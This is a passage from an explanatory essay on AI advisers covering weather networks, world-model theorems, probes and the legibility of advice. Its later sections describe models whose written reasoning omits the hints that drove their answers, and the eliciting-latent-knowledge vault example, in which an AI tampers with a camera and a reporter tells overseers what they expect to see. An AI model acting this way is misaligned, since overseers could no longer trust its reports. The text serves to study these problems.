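where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number that reflects the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre of a storm at 20° latitude, the right-hand side is about 0.05 + 0.0025 metres per second squared. The balance held in the reanalysis. But when Sun and colleagues checked FourCastNet's forecasts, it broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, including in the network that had learned from strong storms and forecast them fairly well. Losing the balance can't by itself explain why the other network failed, then, and a network can be useful while breaking a physical rule.

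Newer networks may do better on some relationships of this kind. WeatherNext 2's training scores each variable and location separately, so nothing directly rewards it for matching a storm's winds to its pressure. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that it still reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure after they allowed for overall differences in strength. In 2025 it also forecast a storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But its peak winds were too weak, and unlike WeatherNext Cyclones it was not trained on the cyclone database.

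The networks also differ from the real atmosphere in how errors grow. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that tiny changes to the starting state grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so the network had no proper "butterfly effect". *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer networks on the growth of errors and the transfer of energy between large and small scales, and calls for better physical constraints. This flaw matters little for predicting whether it will rain on Thursday, but it matters more when a scientist uses a network to study how far ahead anyone could forecast.

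### Combining equations with a network

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval et al., 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which keeps some of the equations. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. The developers trained the two parts together by running forecasts, comparing them with the reanalysis and adjusting the network to reduce the error. This training accounts for how the network's mistakes affect the solver over many steps.

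NeuralGCM matched the best purely learned models of its time for forecasts of up to ten days, and its ensemble was competitive with ECMWF's for up to 15 days. It could also simulate decades of climate when given sea-surface temperatures. But its developers found that it did not extrapolate to a substantially different climate. Although the model kept the equations for large-scale motion, it failed there because its learned part still depended on conditions like those in its training data.

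In practice, most purely learned forecasts depend on a physics model. GraphCast, AIFS and WeatherNext Cyclones all start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that a physics model helped produce. Wessel and colleagues note that the first networks to forecast directly from observations are emerging. If these forecast as well as the others, a physics model will no longer be needed to estimate the starting state.

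### Learning from the atmosphere

These networks learned from records of what the atmosphere did rather than from forecasters' predictions. Experts helped create some of those records, because the cyclone database contains specialists' estimates of each storm's position and strength, but the specialists used observations of the storm to measure what had happened. The hurricane results are good evidence that learning from a system can produce better judgments than its experts make. They don't show how well an imitator would have done, because none of the comparisons included a network trained on the NHC's past forecasts.

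The results are weaker evidence on whether an adviser needs an explicit mechanism, because the networks learned from ERA5, which already contains decades of physical knowledge. A physics model had turned scattered measurements into complete, consistent states, so the networks didn't have to infer the wind over parts of the ocean with no measurements. They also learned ERA5's errors, such as hurricane winds that are too weak. Nobody has equations that could reconstruct the invented hospital's missing severity column in the same way.

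Weather forecasting also avoids several problems from earlier sections. Every forecast can be checked within about two weeks, and no official determines which outcomes are recorded, as a judge does by refusing bail. A forecast may lead people to evacuate, but it doesn't change the hurricane's course, so the Lucas critique doesn't apply. The climate is changing, however, and Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. Networks will therefore increasingly have to forecast conditions outside their training data.

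Most people who use a weather forecast only need to know what the weather will be. A government considering spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would need to know what the spraying would do. Scientists can add the particles to a physics model's equations and calculate the effect, though the model's approximations can introduce errors. A network trained on past weather could predict the effect correctly only if it had learned how the atmosphere responds from natural events, such as the few large volcanic eruptions since 1979.

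## Whether a capable imitator or predictor already contains a causal model

Some researchers think that every sufficiently capable system, whether it forecasts the weather or copies doctors, must learn how the world responds to interventions, even if nobody designed it to. If they are right, copying experts, predicting outcomes and modelling causes will all produce causal models, provided the systems become capable enough.

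A version of this idea dates from 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. The theorem allows a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens, and such a regulator hardly models the system. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often read it that way. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved stronger results.

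### Inferring causes from an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make a decision after someone has intervened in its environment. The agent knows what the intervention was but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible policy's. The paper proves that if regret stays low under a large enough set of interventions, an analyst can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model is exact if the agent always chooses perfectly. For small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

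An invented example shows how the proof works. An adviser predicts whether a lawn will be wet in the morning and scores a point for each correct answer. If the sprinkler runs overnight, the chance of a wet lawn is 80%, but the analyst questioning the adviser doesn't know this. The analyst tells the adviser that the sprinkler will run with probability q, and that otherwise someone will keep the lawn dry. The chance of a wet lawn is then 0.8q, so a perfect adviser switches from "dry" to "wet" when q passes 0.625, because the chance then passes 50%. The analyst varies q to find where the switch happens, then calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

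Suppose that rain gives the lawn a 30% chance of being wet when the sprinkler is off. The analyst says that the sprinkler will stay off with probability q, and that otherwise someone will soak the lawn. The chance of a wet lawn is then 1 − 0.7q, so the adviser switches to "dry" at about q = 0.714, and the analyst can work out the 30% from that value. Together, the answers show that the sprinkler raises the chance of a wet lawn from 30% to 80%. If wet lawns set off sprinklers and not the reverse, forcing the sprinkler on or off would not have changed the answers. Richens and Everitt's procedure extends this to all the variables that affect the agent's score, including ones the agent never observes.

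One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a new treatment, and who must judge which of them are at risk without experimenting. To do this well for any treatment, the doctor needs to know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. The best argument that the two routes converge is that the theorem applies however the agent learned, so an imitator that matched such a doctor under every intervention would need the same knowledge.

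But no real doctor can handle every possible intervention on every variable, and an agent that handles fewer may need only part of the causal model. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, so it applies to judging a patient's risk but not to treating the patient. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to decisions that change the environment.

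### What recordings leave open

Richens and Everitt assume an agent that already adapts well. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, limits what kind of training could produce one. It states that even complete knowledge of which things occur together is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. In the invented hospital, for example, the survival rates without the severity column fit both a harmful treatment and a helpful one.

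The two theorems are compatible, and together they imply that a system trained only on such records generally can't learn to handle every intervention, however well it predicts new records of the same kind, because it would need information that the records don't contain. A language model may get some of this information from reports of experiments, or from experts' explanations of what would happen if someone changed something. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't rule out an imitator of human text learning a causal model.

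*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The network's input includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and this rule predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical network without the dashboard in its input has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

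Extra information causes the failure here, whereas the imitator in the earlier drone footage example failed because it lacked information that the driver had. De Haan and colleagues point to a similar result from a driving simulation, in which one imitator saw the car's recent path and another didn't. The one that saw the path predicted the expert's actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. A medical imitator could fail in the same way if its input included a test that doctors order only once they suspect a certain disease.

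De Haan and colleagues solve this by intervening. They train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about cases where different subsets lead to different actions. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 subsets, but the method doesn't have to try each one separately. More recordings of ordinary driving wouldn't help, because the light and the braking would still occur together.

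### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent can see what state the environment is in, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Let P be one of these transition probabilities. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n successive sub-goals, and that its failure rate is d, meaning that it achieves each goal at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent would. An analyst can then recover P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

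√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))].

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, for n = 51. For n = 501 it is √(0.5/450), or about 0.033.

The proof again depends on finding where a choice switches. For example, an analyst could give a robot a goal that involves pushing a door that sometimes sticks. The robot can achieve the goal in two ways. It can turn left and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or turn right and then push it 100 times, succeeding if it opens more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect robot turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, so the analyst can infer the 30% from where the switch happens. A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, because both choices have similar chances of success when k is near 30.

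In the proof, each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening choice uses one, so n = 51 allows 25 attempts. For an event with a 50% chance, the proportion of successes in 25 attempts has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing this by √0.9 gives the limit of 0.105.

With long goals, P can be estimated even from a poor agent. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, P = 0.5 can still be estimated to within 0.1 at n = 501. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and d = 0.1, the error limit is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned about a side effect that harms one patient in 100.

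Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents always failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance.

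The recovered model leaves some causal questions open. When two things change at the same moment, it doesn't show which causes the other, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Nayebi adds that the model generally can't show what would have happened to the same individual if they had been treated differently. In the invented hospital, 60% of severe patients survive with treatment and 40% without it, but these figures don't show whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

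### Advisers that answer single questions

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without such a model. Suppose the robot only ever has to open the door on its next move, and pushing is the only action that might work. It should push whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer anything about the probability from its choice.

Many advisers are asked only to rank options. A medical adviser, for example, could correctly say which of two drugs is better for a patient without knowing the chance of recovery with either. A long run of correct answers would therefore not prove that it could plan a treatment in which each step depends on the last.

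Some single questions demand much more, such as a request for a five-year plan to reduce a hospital's waiting lists, which covers many successive steps. Richens and Everitt's theorem also applies to single decisions, as long as the adviser makes them well under many different interventions. An adviser that correctly states the chance of recovery with each drug has given the user that part of the causal model. If an adviser only recommends actions, the best evidence that it has a causal model would be good recommendations under a wide range of changed conditions.

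Even an agent with a long-term aim may need only a partial model if that aim never changes. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an analyst who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions. They prove that learning the optimal policy for one fixed reward gives the analyst exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

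### Chance and hidden information

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would qualify, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the new limit is about 0.19 with 25 attempts and 0.046 with 250, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 in the original theorem.

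The result for hidden information is less useful than it sounds. It applies even to an agent that can't tell any of the environment's states apart, because Cifuentes defines the goals by the true states, and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The agent also faces no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first choice it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes acknowledges both points and thinks a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent wouldn't always need to know the hidden states' probabilities. The invented hospital therefore can't use the theorem to recover severity from records that omit it.

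Yamin and colleagues examine hidden conditions more directly. If two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. For example, a driver approaching a bend on a road that looks dry must remember skidding on ice a minute earlier. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never depend on the difference.

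### Boards and maps inside neural networks

The theorems concern what can be inferred from an agent's choices, but researchers can also look for a model inside a network. The best-known attempt uses the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

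Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts the state of each square from the activity inside the network. The probe worked, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it was complex enough that it might have been working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues therefore also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if it labels discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

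These results have held up well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the network's preferred move was legal in 99.94% of positions. Part of the board is easy to guess without working out which discs changed colour, but the simple probe closed 92% of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and perfect accuracy. In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba reported in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game, but only to about 7%. They could also tell from the network's internal activity which rule a move would break.

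Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues for a narrower conclusion, that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. Li and colleagues' editing experiment is good evidence for this because they intervened on the network itself.

The result depends on the training games. In 2024 a team led by Keyon Vafa examined a network trained on real championship games. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the network sometimes allowed a move after one sequence of moves but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, the games it went on to produce were mostly invalid.

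Vafa's team also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always suggested legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from their routes contained impossible streets, and many routes failed when the researchers forced detours. A network trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones. Random routes and random Othello games resemble a randomised trial because they show the results of actions that a sensible driver or player would rarely choose. The data used to imitate experts is usually more like the championship games.

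### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn about gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

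The researchers then trained the network further on a few examples of the gravitational force. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass, and the distance between the bodies had no effect. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered this law.

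Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in Othello. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals without telling the network which were neighbours, so it learned only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but whether it represented the force precisely depended on how many past positions it was given.

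| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in force that a probe could read | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Variation in the ellipse's shape that a probe could read | about 90% | 99.8% |

For a short time step, the laws of motion give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The second network also made better long-range forecasts, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have kept the network that had learned ellipses.

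The difference would matter if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape, but a network that continued the old ellipse would predict another lap. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the force should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this. All their orbits had a central body of the same mass, so even the network given two positions had no data on how the force changes with that mass.

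These experiments used small networks trained on a single task. They show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a causal model, but they can't establish what the largest language models have learned from text that includes Newton's laws and centuries of experiments. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Sun and colleagues' weather network forecast ordinary weather well but failed on storms stronger than any in its training data.

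### Information that nobody can read

Richens and colleagues hope their theorem will help with safety, since people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But they say they have proved only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Extracting the model could take an enormous number of questions. Nayebi estimates that the proof needs roughly n × (number of actions) × (number of states)² goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is 100,000 goals. A patient described by 30 yes-or-no facts can be in more than a billion states, so there are over a billion billion pairs of states to ask about. Practical methods would have to group similar states, and someone would have to decide which differences matter.

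An analyst also has to know that the agent is competent before trusting a model extracted from its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts consistently on its own view of the world, their method recovers that view, whether or not it is correct. If nobody has tried a treatment, there are no results to show whether the agent would choose well. The extracted model might make the agent's assumptions easier to examine, but it couldn't confirm them.

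Probes require fewer questions, but a researcher has to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could search their network for force because physicists already knew it was the quantity that matters. The network never produced Newton's equation. For a disease or an economy, researchers may not yet know which quantities to search for.

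## Which kind of advice people can check

A hospital's AI adviser recommends treating a patient who has a mild illness, although most of the doctors would wait. The adviser may have found a mistake that the doctors share, or it may have made one of its own. The doctors would disagree with it in either case, so they need a way to check the advice other than comparing it with their own judgment.

### Four tests of legibility

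Researchers call an AI system's output legible if people can follow the reasons for it and tell whether they are sound. This covers several separate questions:

- Can a person follow the reasons? A doctor can follow "the treatment stops the infection from spreading", but not a list of a million network weights.
- Did those reasons produce the answer? An adviser that responds mainly to the patient's age may still supply a convincing paragraph about infection.
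- Can someone test the claims? The hospital can compare its records with the claim that 95% of mild patients survive with treatment.
- Can a person locate an error? If the recommendation is wrong, the fault may be in the patient's data, the estimated effect or the calculation.

| | Copy of the doctors | Network trained on outcomes | Explicit causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reasons? | Usually, since they come in doctors' terms | There are none to follow | Yes, if the model is small |
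| Did they produce the answer? | Often unknown | – | Yes, if the computer calculates the answer from the stated mechanism |
| Test the claims? | Many are about what doctors would think | Yes, once outcomes are known | Yes, including intermediate claims |
| Locate an error? | Only if the stated reasons are the real ones | Mostly by finding the kinds of case that go wrong | Yes, by changing one part and recalculating |

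The reasons behind advice matter less when outcomes arrive quickly, as they do for hurricane forecasts. A hospital may wait years for outcomes, so it needs reasons it can examine more than a forecaster does.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Systems that imitate human text give reasons that people can easily follow, because the systems learned from people's explanations. But such an explanation may describe how a person would have reached the answer rather than how the system did. Researchers at Anthropic found a clear case in 2025, when they traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which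 is correct but isn't the method the network used.

Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem more broadly in 2025. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a doctor would have read a medical argument for an answer that the model had chosen because of the hint.

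These figures may understate how useful written reasoning is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing out any steps, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. Later in 2025 the research organisation METR ran similar tests with clues that models could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the clue. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a snap judgment, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the result could differ for models that can do more without writing anything down.

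### Two reporters with the same training answers

An AI system may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. One network, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a possible series of actions, such as closing a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions could leave the diamond unprotected and tamper with the camera so that it shows a false picture. If the predictor forecasts the false picture correctly, it probably represents the tampering somewhere.

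The developers therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training: a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of events into an answer, and a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

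| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| It stays, in full view of the camera | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it, in full view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it while the camera shows a false picture | "No" | "Yes" |

The cases that matter are like the third, but nobody can label them reliably, so the training data contain only cases like the first two. If the labels include human mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. In the invented hospital, training a reporter on the doctors' opinions about mild cases would favour the answer "don't treat", even if the predictor had learned that treatment helps.

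Better labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. A trusted person could tamper with the camera and then label the case truthfully, which would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates a viewer who can think of every trick the person might use would still pass. AI assistants could help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than producing an explanation of it. In their example, a system that explains why a protein folds into its shape might take far more computation to train than one that predicts the shape.

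### Why simple penalties fail

Because the two reporters work differently inside, developers could try to penalise features of the human simulator, such as its complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. A complexity penalty should favour the translator as long as that mapping is simpler than a model of a person. If the predictor represents the vault as particles, the mapping has to define "diamond" in terms of particles, and with a large enough predictor it could become the more complicated of the two.

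Penalising computation time has a similar problem. A translator can reuse the predictor's work, but finding the relevant facts among trillions of variables might still take longer than simulating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this idea more promising, because they can't rule out training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

A third proposal penalises a reporter for waiting until the predictor has finished predicting the video, because a human simulator apparently has to wait that long and a translator doesn't. The counterexample is a careful robber who first fixes the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is fixed, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that stops as soon as it can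 settle either question will therefore answer "safe" sooner than an honest reporter can answer.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault example, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes. One winning proposal penalised answers that change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a false picture in front of the camera faster in each version of the robbery, until the change falls between two frames. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the robbery has hardly changed. But the predictor may store its account as something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the network's internal state only slightly even though it describes a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

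Christiano and colleagues drop a proposal once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely, because they want a method that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their argument therefore doesn't show that ordinary training produces human simulators, or that a penalty would fail in practice. But it does mean that correct answers to questions people can check are weak evidence that a system's answers to other questions are correct.

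### When a world model's concepts differ from ours

The vault's predictor is itself a world model, since it predicts the effects of actions. Learning from the system instead of from experts therefore doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse. A model trained to imitate doctors probably represents diseases much as doctors do, because that helps it predict what they write. A network that learns from the body could sort patients by quantities no doctor has named. For example, researchers who trained a network to predict knee pain from X-rays couldn't tell which features it was using.

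*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the optimistic case. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of dividing up the world are efficient for anyone who has to predict it, so different minds should arrive at similar concepts. A network would then have something close to our concept of a diamond, and researchers could find it and read off its value. Different parts of an AI system would also need to use the same stored information, so the system should tend to store it in a consistent format. If researchers worked out that format, they might be able to read the whole world model at once.

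Chess provides some support for this. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely from games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity. But chess is a favourable case, because people and AlphaZero share a board, pieces and an aim. The optimistic article also cites evidence against a single consistent store of facts in language models. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower changed accordingly, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower.

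### Letting people learn what the model learned

Another approach is to search for knowledge in a form that people can use without translation. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Her example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky is on snow. A network trained on them may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise huskies on grass.

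Imitative generalisation searches for a description, z, with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z).

P(z) measures how plausible people find a description z before seeing the data. The sum measures how well someone who believed z would predict the label of each labelled photo. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the snowy photos equally well. If people find the first description 1,000 times as plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the search picks it over the second. People then use the winning description to label photos of dogs on grass, and a network learns from those labels.

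People can't rate millions of descriptions, so networks learn to imitate their ratings. The developers keep collecting new ratings as the search progresses, so that the networks imitate people only on the kind of case they were trained on. People decide how the lesson from the snowy photos applies to the other photos.

The method could correct the doctors in the invented hospital if it had enough data. The results for the 100 treated and 400 untreated mild patients are about four times as likely if the true survival rates are 95% with treatment and 90% without it as they are if the rate is 91% for both groups. If the doctors consider it ten times as plausible that the treatment does nothing for mild cases, the method will still favour the mistaken description. With ten times as many patients and the same survival rates, the data would favour the correct description by about a million to one,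 which would far outweigh the doctors' prejudice.

The harder problem is deciding what z should be. A text that contained everything a good vision network has learned would be extremely long, and searching efficiently through possible texts is difficult. Barnes doubts that words can convey some kinds of knowledge. People learn dog breeds more easily from pictures than from instructions, and nobody knows what instructions would let a person predict how a protein folds.

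Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People could then use parts of the network as tools without understanding every calculation. But a note could wrongly label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the label would look right on the original photos. A person might notice that the detector responds to snow and not to ears or fur. This check works only if people can understand enough of the network to judge the notes. Christiano and colleagues add that the description that predicts best may not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond", so people could use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond was safe.

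Barnes compares this to microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and have people make decisions using that knowledge, never the network itself. That would be safer than following instructions from a system nobody understands, but it only works if people can learn what the network has learned. She reports that an OpenAI team that built tools for viewing image networks learned a good deal about dog breeds from them.

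### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

The best test so far of whether people can learn from a superhuman network comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, then searched for directions in the network's internal activity that scored higher throughout the preferred line.

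Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching. The researchers showed examples of each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if the examples helped that version with new positions. They also required the concept to fit the network's activity on AlphaZero's games better than its activity on human games. For each remaining concept, they selected positions that illustrated it.

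Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts, which nobody had described to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
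| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they found 13 of 52 moves before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One position illustrates what they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, but AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. Players know each of these ideas, but combining them this way seems to have been new.

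The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of positions could also explain some of the improvement. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that after the lesson the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

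The grandmasters learned from examples, as Barnes suggests people learn dog breeds. The method produces no written description of a concept, so they could apply an idea that no one could state. That may be enough in chess, where players can test an idea by playing it out. A surgeon who learned an unnamed pattern from examples would have no comparable way to test it before operating.

### Reading an explicit model

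An explicit causal model avoids part of this problem because people choose its variables or can read them. In LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, the Explainer proposes plain-language statements that feed into the final answer, and the system can show them to the user as a trace of its reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues want predictions to pass through this readable structure, which they expect would make goals harder to hide. A chatbot, by comparison, can write an explanation that played no part in its answer.

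A trace can still leave out the real reason for an answer. Bengio and colleagues allow the Predictor to answer either directly or by averaging over the Explainer's statements, and a trace would reveal little about how it reached a direct answer. Even when it averages, the Predictor may lower its estimate of a patient's chance of recovery because of an allergy that the trace doesn't mention. The estimate could then be accurate, but a doctor reading the trace wouldn't know why it was so low. Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem in the vault example is "not fully resolved", because the network may contain information that no statement in words can express.

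This is harder to avoid in large models, because even twenty true-or-false statements have more than a million possible combinations, and a model of a patient might need thousands of statements. The more the Explainer leaves out, the easier the trace is to read, but the less of the Predictor's information it contains. Physics-based weather models have a similar problem. Meteorologists can read every equation, but they can't follow millions of grid points through 1,440 time steps. They can instead change one formula, such as the one for clouds, and rerun the forecast to see what difference it makes.

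Economists have long made a similar complaint about structural models, that readers can see all the equations but not which facts drive the result. In 2017, Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed addressing this by calculating an estimate's sensitivity, which is roughly how much it would change if one of the assumptions were slightly wrong. In a 2020 paper, they described research as transparent when it helps readers who doubt an assumption work out what their doubts imply for the result.

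The earlier example of a tax shows how this works. There, a price rise of 3 and a fall in sales of 6 after a bad harvest gave an estimate of 2 for b, buyers' response to price. Suppose a reader thinks the bad weather also kept shoppers at home, and that this accounts for s units of the fall. Then

b = (6 − s) / 3,

so every unit of s lowers the estimate by a third. If s is 1.5, b is 1.5, and a tax of 6 would raise the price by 2.4 instead of 2. The reader can work this out without rerunning the model or sharing the economist's view of the weather.

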